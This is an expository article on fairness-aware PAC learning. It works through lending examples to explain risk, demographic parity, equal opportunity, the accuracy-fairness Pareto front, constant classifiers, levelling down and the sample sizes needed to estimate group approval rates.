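# Accuracy, fairness and PAC learning: whether a learner can reach the Pareto front

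## What it means for a learner to reach the Pareto front

Fairness-aware learning is the part of machine learning that seeks classifiers that make few mistakes and treat groups of people alike. In the simplest case, a classifier is a rule with two possible outputs, such as granting or refusing a loan. Accuracy and fairness can conflict, because the rule with the fewest mistakes may favour one group. A rule is on the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no other available rule is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Improving on such a rule in one respect therefore means giving something up in the other.

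Anyone who knew the population completely could calculate the Pareto front. In practice, a policymaker has only a finite number of observations, often far more from one group than from the other, so she ends up with an approximation to the rule she wanted, as Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) point out in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*. Learning theory studies how good an approximation a learning algorithm can guarantee, but a clear answer requires some definitions.

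### Examples, classifiers and learners

This section uses the setting of *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021). Each example is a triple (x, a, y). For a bank, x might hold an applicant's income and repayment record, a gives the applicant's group as 0 or 1, and y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The sample S consists of n independent draws from an unknown probability distribution P over these triples. P0 is the smaller group's share of the population.

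The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers the learner may choose from. Each classifier h takes x and returns 0 or 1. It does not take a as an input; the sample records a so that the learner can compare how the two groups fare. In some fields, there is a legal reason to leave a out. Fallah and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lending decisions based on race or sex, and that lawyers commonly read it as ruling out separate models for separate groups. Leaving a out does not remove all information about group membership, though, since other features often reveal it.

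The risk of a classifier is the probability that it errs on a fresh example:

R(h) = P(h(X) ≠ Y).

The learner cannot compute this because P is unknown, but it can compute the empirical risk, which is the fraction of the sample that h gets wrong.

A learner is any function that takes a sample of any size and returns a classifier. Konstantinov and Lampert put no limit on its running time, so an impossibility result in their setting is due to missing information rather than limited computation. Their learners are proper, meaning that they must return a classifier in H, while an improper learner may return one outside H.

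### The PAC guarantee

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The model goes back to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why it has two tolerances. A learner can hardly be exactly right, because some cases are so rare that the sample may miss them; hence the error allowance ε. Nor can it be approximately right with certainty, because an unlucky draw may produce a very unrepresentative sample; hence the failure probability δ. For risk alone, the guarantee runs as follows:

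There is a learner that meets the following guarantee for every ε > 0 and δ > 0. Given at least n₀ samples, its output has risk at most min_{h ∈ H} R(h) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size n₀ may depend on ε and δ, but the same n₀ works for every distribution P.

The learner is chosen before the distribution, so one learner and one sample size have to work for every population. If the distribution P were chosen first, the task would be trivial, since a "learner" could ignore the data and return the best classifier for P. Impossibility results show that for every learner there is some distribution on which it fails with a fixed probability, however large the sample.

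In Valiant's original model, a rule in a known class generates the labels, so the class contains a rule with zero risk. The agnostic version above drops that assumption and compares the learner with the best member of H, which may itself have high risk.

For a finite class and clean data, a very plain learner meets the guarantee. Empirical risk minimisation returns the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample. To see why it works, fix one classifier. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that such an average strays from its true value by more than ε/2. The bound is 2·exp(−nε²/2). Adding it up over all members of H gives at most 2|H|·exp(−nε²/2) for the probability that any of them strays that far, and this sum drops to δ once

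n ≥ 2·ln(2|H|/δ) / ε².

From then on, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε/2 of the truth. The chosen classifier's apparent risk is no higher than that of the best classifier. Its real risk can exceed its apparent risk by up to ε/2, and the best classifier's apparent risk can exceed its real risk by up to another ε/2, so the chosen classifier's real risk is at most ε above the best possible in the class. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 4,239 examples for five classifiers and 15,292 for five million, because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the class size.

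This argument relies on uniform convergence, which means that the sample estimates are close to the true values for all classifiers in the class at once. Closeness for each classifier separately is not enough, because the learner picks its classifier after looking at the data and tends to pick one that looks better on the sample than it really is.

Many infinite classes have the property too. Whether a class has it depends on its VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the bank approves everyone whose credit score exceeds some cutoff. There are infinitely many cutoffs, but the VC dimension is 1. A single applicant can be approved or refused, depending on the cutoff, but no cutoff approves the lower-scoring of two applicants and refuses the other. If the rule may instead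 approve everyone in an interval of scores, the dimension is 2. For binary classification, a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient both for uniform convergence of risk and for some learner to meet the PAC guarantee.

### Two measures of disparity

Fairness has many formal definitions, and Konstantinov and Lampert work with two that they call arguably the most widely adopted. Both are still in use, for example by Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*.

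Demographic parity holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. Real classifiers seldom achieve this exactly, so the useful quantity is the gap, which is the disparity for this notion:

D(h) = | P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) |.

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people whose true label is positive. Let t₀ be the share of such people in group 0 who receive a positive prediction, that is, P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1), and let t₁ be the corresponding share in group 1. The disparity is then

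D(h) = | t₀ − t₁ |.

This second notion comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). In its lending example, people who would pay back a loan should have an equal chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The definition places no condition on those who would default.

A classifier's disparity depends on the fairness measure used, as a hypothetical bank illustrates. Out of every 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to group 0 and 800 to group 1. In group 0, 80 would repay; in group 1, 480 would. A classifier approves 60 people in group 0, of whom 50 would repay, and 400 people in group 1, of whom 360 would repay. It wrongly refuses 150 applicants and wrongly approves 50, so its risk is 0.20. It approves 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, so its disparity under demographic parity is 0.20. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 62.5%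 of group 0 and 75% of group 1, so its disparity under equal opportunity is 0.125.

A perfect predictor, which approves exactly the people who would repay, has approval rates of 40% and 60%. Its disparity is 0.20 under demographic parity, no better than the flawed classifier's, but zero under equal opportunity. This is one of Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity. The other is that a bank can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Equal opportunity, however, relies on the recorded labels being correct. If past prejudice shaped them, a classifier can satisfy the definition and still pass the prejudice on.

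### Domination and the front

Each classifier has two numbers, its risk and its disparity, and smaller is better for both. One classifier dominates another when it is at least as good in both and strictly better in one. For many pairs of classifiers, neither dominates the other, so there is usually no single best one. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, give the standard definition for any number of objectives: a member of the class is Pareto-optimal if no other member dominates it. With these two objectives, the Pareto front is the set of risk and disparity pairs of the Pareto-optimal members.

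Suppose the bank has five classifiers to choose from and measures disparity by demographic parity. The classifier from the worked example is h₂, and h₅ approves everyone.

| Classifier | Risk | Disparity | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.14 | 0.30 | yes |
| h₂ | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |
| h₃ | 0.22 | 0.24 | no: h₂ is better in both |
| h₄ | 0.24 | 0.05 | yes |
| h₅ | 0.44 | 0.00 | yes |

Four of the five predictors are on the front, including one that is wrong about 44% of applicants, so being undominated is only weak evidence that a predictor is good. Whether a predictor is undominated also depends on what else is in the class. If the class also included the perfect predictor, with risk 0 and disparity 0.20, h₁ and h₂ would no longer be on the front.

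Sometimes the front is a single point. If H contains a perfect predictor and the bank measures disparity by equal opportunity, that predictor has risk 0 and disparity 0, so it dominates every classifier whose risk or disparity is above 0. Konstantinov and Lampert use such cases to compare a learner with one ideal classifier on both risk and disparity.

### Three things that "reaching the front" can mean

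When the front has several points, a promise to reach it is ambiguous.

On the least demanding reading, the learner may return any undominated classifier. Because it works from a sample, its output may exceed some classifier on the front by at most ε in risk and at most ε in disparity. For the bank, either h₁ or h₅ would count as a success.

Someone may instead decide in advance how much risk one unit of disparity is worth, call this λ, and look for the classifier that minimises R(h) + λD(h). In the table, any λ below 0.4 selects h₁, any λ between 0.4 and 4 selects h₄, and anything higher selects h₅. No λ selects h₂, even though it is on the front. A mixture of the values of h₁ and h₄ with disparity 0.20 would have risk 0.18, so for every λ at least one of those two has a lower weighted sum than h₂. Súkeník and Lampert describe this as a general limit of weighted sums, which can miss parts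 of a front that is not convex. Minimising the larger of the two numbers, suitably weighted, can reach those parts. With equal weights it picks h₂, whose larger number is 0.20, against 0.24 for h₃ and h₄, 0.30 for h₁ and 0.44 for h₅.

The gap is related to how few classifiers the bank has. Sharma and colleagues place no restriction on the classifier, allow it to use group membership as an input, and assume that the probability of a positive label varies continuously across people. Under these conditions, every classifier on the front minimises the weighted objective for some λ. For demographic parity, λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population, which for the bank would be 0.8. By contrast, in the five-member class, h₅ minimises the objective only when λ is at least 4.

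The remaining possibility is to cap disparity, making the target the most accurate classifier with disparity at most τ. A cap of 0.25 selects h₂ and a cap of 0.10 selects h₄. In a finite class, every point on the front is selected by a cap equal to its own disparity. Requiring disparity of at most τ differs from requiring exactly τ, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) plots both versions in a simulation. With exact disparity, the lowest loss first falls as disparity grows, then rises because producing a very large disparity also raises the loss. With a cap, the lowest loss falls or stays level as the cap increases, as expected of a Pareto front.

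The three targets differ in what they require of a sample. Suppose a learner computes the front of its sample and returns any classifier on it, and suppose we replace h₃ with a classifier that has risk exactly 0.20 and disparity 0.24. h₂ dominates this new classifier because it has the same risk and 0.04 less disparity. But in about half of all large samples, the new classifier makes slightly fewer errors than h₂ and so appears undominated. The learner can then return it, and its excess disparity stays at 0.04 however much data the bank collects. Súkeník and Lampert proved that, in general, when estimates of both objectives converge uniformly, every classifier on the true front has a counterpart on the sample's front that is nearly as good on both objectives, but the sample's front can also contain classifiers that are not close to any on the true front.

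A learner can avoid the trap by aiming to minimise a weighted objective R + λD, with λ > 0. Suppose its output h is within ε of the minimum. In a finite class, some undominated g has risk and disparity no higher than h's. The weighted objective of g is at least the minimum, so that of h is at most ε higher. Therefore h exceeds g by at most ε in risk and ε/λ in disparity. A learner that is free to choose λ can thus get near the front whenever it can minimise the weighted objective, but it cannot always control where on the front it ends up. For example, at λ = 0.4 both h₁ and h₄ score 0.26, so a learner may return either, though one has six times the disparity of the other.

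Of the targets, a cap is the most sensitive to small changes in disparity. With τ = 0.20, the right answer is h₂, whose disparity is exactly 0.20. If its disparity were 0.2001, the right answer would be h₄, which has a risk of 0.24 instead of 0.20. A learner cannot reliably distinguish these two cases from a finite sample, so guarantees for caps usually allow the disparity to exceed τ slightly.

### Who chooses λ or τ

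The mathematics does not determine the value of λ or τ. Konstantinov and Lampert prove their results for any fixed λ and leave its value "to be determined by the entity issuing the learner", based on legal and ethical considerations. Fallah and colleagues use a related weight, which sets how much one group's prediction error counts relative to the other's, to reflect which group's errors harm society more. If one group makes up 90% of the population, a weight of 0.9 on its error is natural for a planner who counts every person equally. A planner who fears that the smaller group will be overlooked might choose 0.5.

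The form of the limit is also a choice. Hardt and colleagues mention the "80% rule" from the legal literature, which compares selection rates as a ratio. The bank's classifier h₂ approves 30% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.6, so it falls short of the required 0.8. Rates of 4% and 8% have a worse ratio, 0.5, although they differ by only 0.04.

The law on this is in dispute in the United States. The rule appears in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination, uses these guidelines to apply Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the agency's interpretation of the Act's disparate-impact provisions, including the guidelines, is unconstitutional. The National Law Review reported that the agency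 planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. A theorem about learners holds regardless of what cap the law sets, or whether it sets one.

### The question and eight versions of it

Konstantinov and Lampert asked in 2021 (journal version 2022) whether any learner can be guaranteed, in the PAC sense, to reach a point on the accuracy-fairness front. They proved that no learner can do so for all finite hypothesis classes when an adversary has replaced part of the sample. They considered whole families of classes because a single class may contain a constant classifier, which is perfectly fair whatever the data, as they explain in the shorter workshop paper *On the Impossibility of Fairness-Aware Learning from Corrupted Data* (2021).

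Whether a learner can reach the Pareto front depends on the learning problem, as eight examples illustrate. In the first four, the learner picks from a given class of classifiers under a group notion of fairness. The class contains a constant classifier in the first, is finite with clean data in the second, and consists of two classifiers with a corrupted sample in the third. The fourth covers classes of finite VC dimension under the same corruption, where the question is how close the best learner can get to the front. The other four have different setups: classifiers may randomise, fairness means treating similar individuals similarly, one linear predictor has to serve two groups, or the labels may follow any rule.

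## A class that contains a constant classifier

A bank that approves or refuses everyone who applies treats both groups of applicants identically. If the hypothesis class contains either rule, a learner can be perfectly fair without looking at any data, although it may be very inaccurate.

### Zero disparity under every distribution

Take a constant classifier, so that h(x) = c for every x, where c is 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse). For demographic parity:

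P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) = c, because the prediction is c whoever the applicant is.

P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1) = c, for the same reason.

D(h) = |c − c| = 0.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who would repay, and the prediction is c for them too:

t₀ = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = c.

t₁ = P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1) = c.

D(h) = |c − c| = 0.

This assumes only that both groups contain people who would repay, since otherwise some of these probabilities would be undefined. A learner can therefore ignore its sample, return h, and achieve zero disparity with certainty, even if someone has tampered with the sample. A learner that ignores its sample cannot guarantee accuracy, because every classifier is wrong about everyone in some population.

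Rothblum and Yona (2018) point out in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that a constant predictor also perfectly satisfies metric fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar individuals. They therefore aim for learners that are both fair and accurate.

Constants are also why Konstantinov and Lampert ask about whole families of classes. To show that no learner succeeds on every finite class, they need just one finite class on which every learner fails. They have to construct it explicitly because an arbitrary class might contain a constant. Adding a constant to the class they construct would make perfect fairness achievable again, though with lower accuracy.

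### Which notions of fairness a constant satisfies

Some other notions of fairness are harder for a constant classifier to satisfy. Suppose that 30% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 would repay (the groups' base rates). The table gives the figures for group 0 and then group 1.

| Notion | What must match between the groups | Approve everyone | Refuse everyone | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | share approved | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | yes |
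| Equal opportunity | share approved among those who would repay | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | yes |
| Equalized odds | the same share, and also the share approved among those who would default | 100%, 100% for both | 0%, 0% for both | yes |
| Equal error rates | share misclassified | 70%, 40% | 30%, 60% | no |
| Predictive parity | share who would repay, among those approved and among those refused | 30%, 60% of those approved | 30%, 60% of those refused | no |
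| Calibration by group | share who would repay at each score, which must also equal the score | 30%, 60% at score 1 | 30%, 60% at score 0 | no |

Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds compare how often groups receive a positive prediction, so a constant classifier satisfies them by giving everyone the same prediction. The other three criteria, equal overall error rates, predictive parity and calibration, depend on how predictions relate to true labels. For a constant prediction, that relation depends only on the base rate, so a difference in base rates appears as unfairness. If the base rates were equal, a constant would have equal error rates and would satisfy predictive parity as far as it is defined. A constant score equal to the common base rate would also be calibrated. If the base rates are 30% for group 0 and 60% for group 1, no single score is calibrated for both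 groups. When the groups are the same size, a score of 0.45 is correct for the whole population but too high for group 0 and too low for group 1.

A constant classifier leaves half of the predictive parity comparison undefined. If the bank approves everyone, there are no refused applicants to compare. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that, if such undefined cases are allowed, a classifier can satisfy predictive parity by approving everyone in the group with the higher base rate and nobody in the other. In the example, 60% of the approved applicants would repay and 30% of the refused ones would, but neither figure has a counterpart in the other group. Predictive parity therefore also has a trivial solution, but its disparity is 1, the largest possible, under both demographic parity and equal opportunity.

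A coin toss is another trivial rule. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, note that a completely random classifier is perfectly fair by almost all measures, though few people would accept its inaccuracy and arbitrariness. A fair coin even has equal error rates, because on average it misclassifies half of each group, whatever the base rates. It still fails predictive parity, because 30% of the approved applicants in group 0 would repay, compared with 60% in group 1.

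### Reaching the front without learning

Suppose H contains both constant classifiers. Approving everyone is wrong with probability P(Y = 0), and refusing everyone is wrong with probability P(Y = 1), so the better of the two, c, has a risk of at most 1/2. If some g in H dominates c, then D(g) ≤ D(c) = 0, so g is also perfectly fair and must have a lower risk than c. Therefore, c is on the Pareto front unless H contains a perfectly fair classifier that is more accurate.

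A small class often has no such classifier, because a rule that uses the features seldom has a disparity of exactly zero. In the earlier bank example, h₅ approves everyone and has risk 0.44, while h₄ has risk 0.24 and disparity 0.05. Although h₄ makes 200 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants, it does not dominate h₅, and would not even if its disparity were 0.0001.

The learner needs very little data to choose the better constant, since it can predict the majority label in its sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, if n ≥ 2·ln(1/δ)/ε², its risk is at most ε above the better constant's with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, this requires 2,397 examples, regardless of the number of classifiers in H.

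A learner needs no data if the goal is only weak Pareto optimality, which Wei and Niethammer distinguish from Pareto optimality. A choice is weakly Pareto-optimal if no alternative is strictly better on every objective. A constant classifier has zero disparity, and no classifier can have less, so both constants are weakly Pareto-optimal under every distribution. In the bank example, refusing everyone is the less accurate constant and is wrong about 56% of applicants, but it is still weakly Pareto-optimal.

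A useful guarantee must therefore specify which point on the front the learner should reach, as the weighted objective does. At λ = 1, the best score in the bank example is 0.29, for h₄, and h₅ scores 0.44, so a learner that always returns h₅ falls short by 0.15 however much data it has. Rothblum and Yona instead treat fairness as a fixed requirement, of the kind a regulator might impose, and compare the learner's accuracy with that of the best predictor in the class that meets it. Under either approach, a learner can no longer succeed by returning a constant classifier regardless of the data, although a constant is still the right answer for some populations.

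### When no fair predictor beats a constant

*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) defines trivial accuracy as the accuracy of the better constant classifier, max{P(Y = 0), P(Y = 1)}. A predictor is non-trivial if it is more accurate than that. The term comes from earlier work showing that no learner can guarantee differential privacy, equal opportunity and non-trivial accuracy together. Differential privacy limits how much a learner's output can depend on any one person's record. Pinzón and colleagues drop the privacy requirement and show that, for some populations, equal opportunity alone rules out non-trivial accuracy.

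They consider every possible predictor, including those that use group membership and those that randomise, so a poor choice of hypothesis class cannot be the cause. One of their examples has a single yes-or-no feature x. In lending terms, with 800 applicants, it looks like this:

| Group | x | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 150 (75%) |
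| 1 | 1 | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Of the 800 applicants, 520 would repay, so approving everyone is right 65% of the time. The most accurate predictor refuses the 300 applicants in the first row, because fewer than half of them would repay. It makes 550 correct decisions, or 68.75%. But it refuses 135 of the 210 people in group 0 who would repay, while approving all 310 such people in group 1, so its disparity under equal opportunity is 0.64.

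To restore equal opportunity, the lender must refuse the same share of would-be repayers in both groups. Suppose that share is 10%, or 21 people in group 0 and 31 in group 1. In group 0, the most accurate way to do this is to refuse about 47 applicants from the first row. About 26 of these refusals are correct and 21 are wrong, so the lender makes roughly 5 more correct decisions than if it approved everyone. In group 1, the most accurate way is to refuse about 41 applicants with x = 0. Only about 10 of these refusals are correct and 31 are wrong, so the lender makes roughly 21 fewer correct decisions. Overall, it makes about 16 fewer.

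A larger share increases the loss at least in proportion, because the lender eventually runs out of the people whose refusal reduces accuracy least. With a share of zero, the lender cannot refuse anyone in the first row either, because it cannot tell which of them would repay. Approving everyone is therefore the most accurate predictor that satisfies equal opportunity.

Pinzón and colleagues prove that such populations exist for any set of at least two feature values. In their construction, one group makes up more than half of the population, and each of its members is more likely than not to have a positive label. The most accurate predictor refuses some people in the smaller group, but matching those refusals in the majority would lose more accuracy than the refusals in the smaller group gain. The result extends to equalized odds, which includes equal opportunity as one of its two requirements.

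The construction depends on label noise, meaning that people with the same features and group can have different labels. The records need not contain errors. Two applicants may look identical to the bank and yet only one of them repays. Without noise, the perfect predictor would be available, which has equal opportunity and beats both constants whenever both labels occur. (In a restricted hypothesis class the perfect predictor may be missing, in which case the conflict can arise without noise.)

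The conflict cannot occur if each group contains some people whose chance of a positive label is above one half and some whose chance is below. Suppose refusing everyone is the better constant classifier. The lender can instead approve a small random fraction of the likely repayers in each group. These approvals are right more often than wrong, so accuracy rises, and the lender can adjust the two fractions to make the approval rates among would-be repayers equal. If approving everyone is the better constant classifier, the same argument works with a few refusals among the likely defaulters. If one group's likely defaulters include nobody who would repay, refusing some of them and no one else preserves equal opportunity.

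In the example, the condition fails because everyone in group 1 has at least a 75% chance of repaying. More generally, when equal opportunity and non-trivial accuracy conflict, the most accurate decision is the same for everybody in at least one group. This should be uncommon when the features are informative.

Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2023), in *On the incompatibility of accuracy and equal opportunity*, the longer journal version, looked for the conflict in Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. They had to alter the data to produce it. They kept the six most relevant columns, reduced each to two values, and randomly lowered the rate of positive labels by 30% for both sexes. The most accurate rule satisfying equal opportunity was then to refuse everyone. But an ordinary random forest they trained on the altered data was also most accurate when it refused everyone. The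 loss of information may therefore explain much of the result, and the theorem is better evidence of the conflict than this dataset.

### Levelling down

In the lending example, equal opportunity helps group 0, though with other numbers it can help nobody. The most accurate predictor approves only 36% of the applicants in group 0 who would repay, while the fair predictor approves all of them and group 1 loses nothing.

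Suppose a lender has 400 applicants in each group. In group 1, 100 applicants have a 60% chance of repaying and 300 have a 20% chance. In group 0, everyone has a 20% chance. The most accurate rule approves only the 100 applicants with a 60% chance and is right 77.5% of the time. It approves half of the would-be repayers in group 1 and none in group 0. To match an approval rate of even 10% among group 1's would-be repayers, the lender would have to approve 40 applicants in group 0, of whom 32 would default. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity is to refuse everyone, which is right 75% of the time. Compared with the first rule, it denies loans to 60 people who would have repaid and gives no additional loans to group 0. Refusing everyone is also best under the weighted objective, which doesn't require exact equality, whenever λ exceeds 0.05.

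Philosophers call this levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the levelling-down objection to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp. The objection is to the view that equality is good in itself, which implies that reducing inequality is an improvement in at least one respect, even when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Critics find this hard to believe because it is unclear for whom things have improved.

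Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to fairness measures in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates but does not fix the rate, so approving everyone satisfies it and so does approving no one. They cite Jackson, Mississippi, as a historical case of the latter. The city closed all its public swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

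Their main example is a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can first relabel as high risk some Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which catches more cancers but causes some false alarms. A gap may remain when further relabelling would reduce accuracy too much. The developers can still close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but this misses more cancers among white patients and does not help Black patients.

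Combining parity with accuracy excludes many of the useless classifiers that parity alone allows, but Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the combination also produces levelling down. Changing the predictions a classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain such cases. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. They ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. The toolkits' standard reports gave only the gap between the groups, so a user could not see that one group's rate had fallen. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that these runs do not show how much of the fall was avoidable.

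Meta's deployed ad system raises a similar concern. Meta agreed in a legal settlement to reduce disparities in who sees certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced the disparities the settlement measures, but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. The settlement's metrics contain no safeguard against this.

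Most egalitarians are pluralists who value welfare as well as equality, so they can agree that closing the pools was worse overall. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this and allow that levelling down can sometimes serve a further purpose. Benton County, Oregon, once stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, in order to help extend the right to all. A pluralist needs a reason of this kind to justify levelling down, and a measure of disparity cannot provide one because it does not record how well off anyone is.

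Another defence is that parity should lead developers to collect better data. Mittelstadt and colleagues support using parity as a diagnostic, because a gap is a sign that a system may be harming one group, and better data is among the remedies they prefer to levelling down. In the lending example, suppose the lender obtains a new feature that identifies 50 applicants in group 0 with an 80% chance of repaying. It can then approve these 50 along with the 100 promising applicants in group 1. It would then approve half of the would-be repayers in each group, so equal opportunity would hold, and accuracy would rise to 81.25%, higher than the best rule without a fairness requirement achieved before. Whether such a feature exists, and whether collecting it is acceptable, depends on the case.

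Another option is to replace equality between groups with a minimum rate for every group, which Mittelstadt and colleagues propose and call levelling up. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) explains why equality between groups can be a problem even in criteria inspired by other theories of justice. For example, some theories hold that everyone should have enough, but a criterion that requires the same share of people in each group to have enough can be met by lowering the share in every group. A minimum level avoids that. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining the two approaches by requiring equal expected benefit and a baseline for each group, so that equality cannot be achieved by making the better-off group worse off.

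*OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that implements minimum rates. In one demonstration on images of skin conditions, it maximises accuracy while requiring a recall of at least 0.7 in each group, where recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. This minimum rules out refusing everyone, which has a recall of 0, but not approving everyone, which has a recall of 1. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) discusses why, if people are harmed by not being selected, we don't select everyone and do without machine learning. Often the reason is limited capacity. If a clinic can screen only 20% of its patients, it cannot select everyone, and selecting 20% at random finds only about 20% of the cases. No constant rule, random or not, can then reach a recall of 0.7, and whether any classifier can depends on how well the features predict the disease.

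## A finite class learned from clean data

A learner that can't fall back on a constant classifier needs data to achieve fairness as well as accuracy. If the class is finite and nobody has tampered with the sample, the learner can succeed by computing every classifier's weighted objective on the sample and returning the one with the lowest value. The proof resembles the earlier one for risk, but it also requires accurate estimates of both groups' approval rates, and the smaller group supplies fewer observations.

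### The guarantee

Suppose the bank measures disparity by demographic parity and has n examples, n₀ from group 0 and n₁ from group 1. In the population, classifier h approves a share r₀(h) of group 0 and a share r₁(h) of group 1. A hat marks the sample value, so R̂(h) is the empirical risk and D̂(h) = |r̂₀(h) − r̂₁(h)|. The learner returns the classifier ĥ that minimises R̂(h) + λD̂(h).

By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of m independent outcomes, each 0 or 1, strays from its true value by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2mt²). The risk estimate is an average over the whole sample, so m = n. The approval rate of group 0 is an average over that group's members only, so m = n₀, and for group 1 m = n₁. This makes 3|H| estimates in all. Let L = ln(6|H|/δ). Each estimate strays by more than √(L/(2m)) with probability at most δ/(3|H|), and these probabilities add up to at most δ.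 With probability at least 1 − δ, then, three bounds hold for every classifier in H at once:

|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ √(L/(2n))

|r̂₀(h) − r₀(h)| ≤ √(L/(2n₀))

|r̂₁(h) − r₁(h)| ≤ √(L/(2n₁))

The error in the disparity is at most the sum of the errors in the two approval rates. The weighted objective of every classifier is therefore accurate to within

Δ = √(L/(2n)) + λ·[√(L/(2n₀)) + √(L/(2n₁))].

As with risk alone, an error of up to Δ can enter twice, so ĥ comes within 2Δ of the best weighted objective in the class. By the earlier argument for weighted objectives, some undominated classifier is at most 2Δ better than ĥ in risk and at most 2Δ/λ better in disparity.

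Δ shrinks to zero as the number of examples from each group grows, but a PAC guarantee also needs one sample size that works for every distribution. Such a sample size exists only if the minority share P0 has a lower limit above zero. If one person in a billion belonged to group 0, a sample of a million would probably contain nobody from that group, and no learner could estimate from the sample how a classifier treats it.

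The concentration technique comes from earlier work. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) used it for equalized odds, where the error depends on the rarest combination of group and true label. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) extended it to any fairness notion that compares averages over fixed sets of people, such as all members of a group or all those who would repay. This does not include predictive parity, which compares averages over the people the classifier approves, because that set changes with the classifier. If a classifier approves only three people in the sample, those averages must be estimated from three observations.

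### How much data the smaller group requires

Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers, the minority share is 0.1, and δ = 0.05, so that L = ln(120,000) ≈ 11.7. For every estimate to be within 0.05 of the truth, each group needs 11.7/(2 × 0.05²), or about 2,340 examples. The larger group easily has enough, but the smaller one averages that many only when the whole sample has 23,400. Since the smaller group's exact number is random, the bank should collect a few more. With 25,000 examples, the chance of getting fewer than 2,340 from the smaller group is below 1 in 1,000.

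If 0.05 is the error in the learner's final result, the requirement is higher, because the learner can lose 2Δ and Δ contains three errors. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the sample contains the groups in their exact proportions.

| Requirement | P0 = 0.5 | P0 = 0.1 | P0 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate within 0.05 of the truth | 4,680 | 23,400 | 234,000 |
| Weighted objective within 0.05 of the best | 137,000 | 255,000 | 1,350,000 |

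For risk alone, the earlier formula gives 8,478 examples, whatever the group sizes.

At 25,000 examples, the error bound is 0.015 for the risk, 0.016 for the larger group's approval rate and 0.048 for the smaller group's. If the bank used more people to improve its estimates of the approval rates, another 2,500 from the smaller group would reduce Δ by 18%, while another 22,500 from the larger group would reduce it by only 6%. The bank would not need to know whether the additional people repaid, since an approval rate does not depend on the true label.

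It would need to know for equal opportunity, where only people who would repay count. If 40% of the smaller group would repay, they make up 4% of the population, and the 23,400 in the table becomes 58,500.

These are worst-case figures, and a bank may do well with less data, but its results will still depend on the size of the smaller group's sample. When a classifier approves half of a group, a sample of 100 members gives an estimate of the approval rate with a standard error of 0.05, and examples from the other group don't reduce that error. Woodworth and colleagues call this dependence unavoidable and consider it a reason to seek out data on minorities. The number of classifiers matters much less, since going from a thousand to a million raises the data requirement by 59%.

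### Infinite classes and computing time

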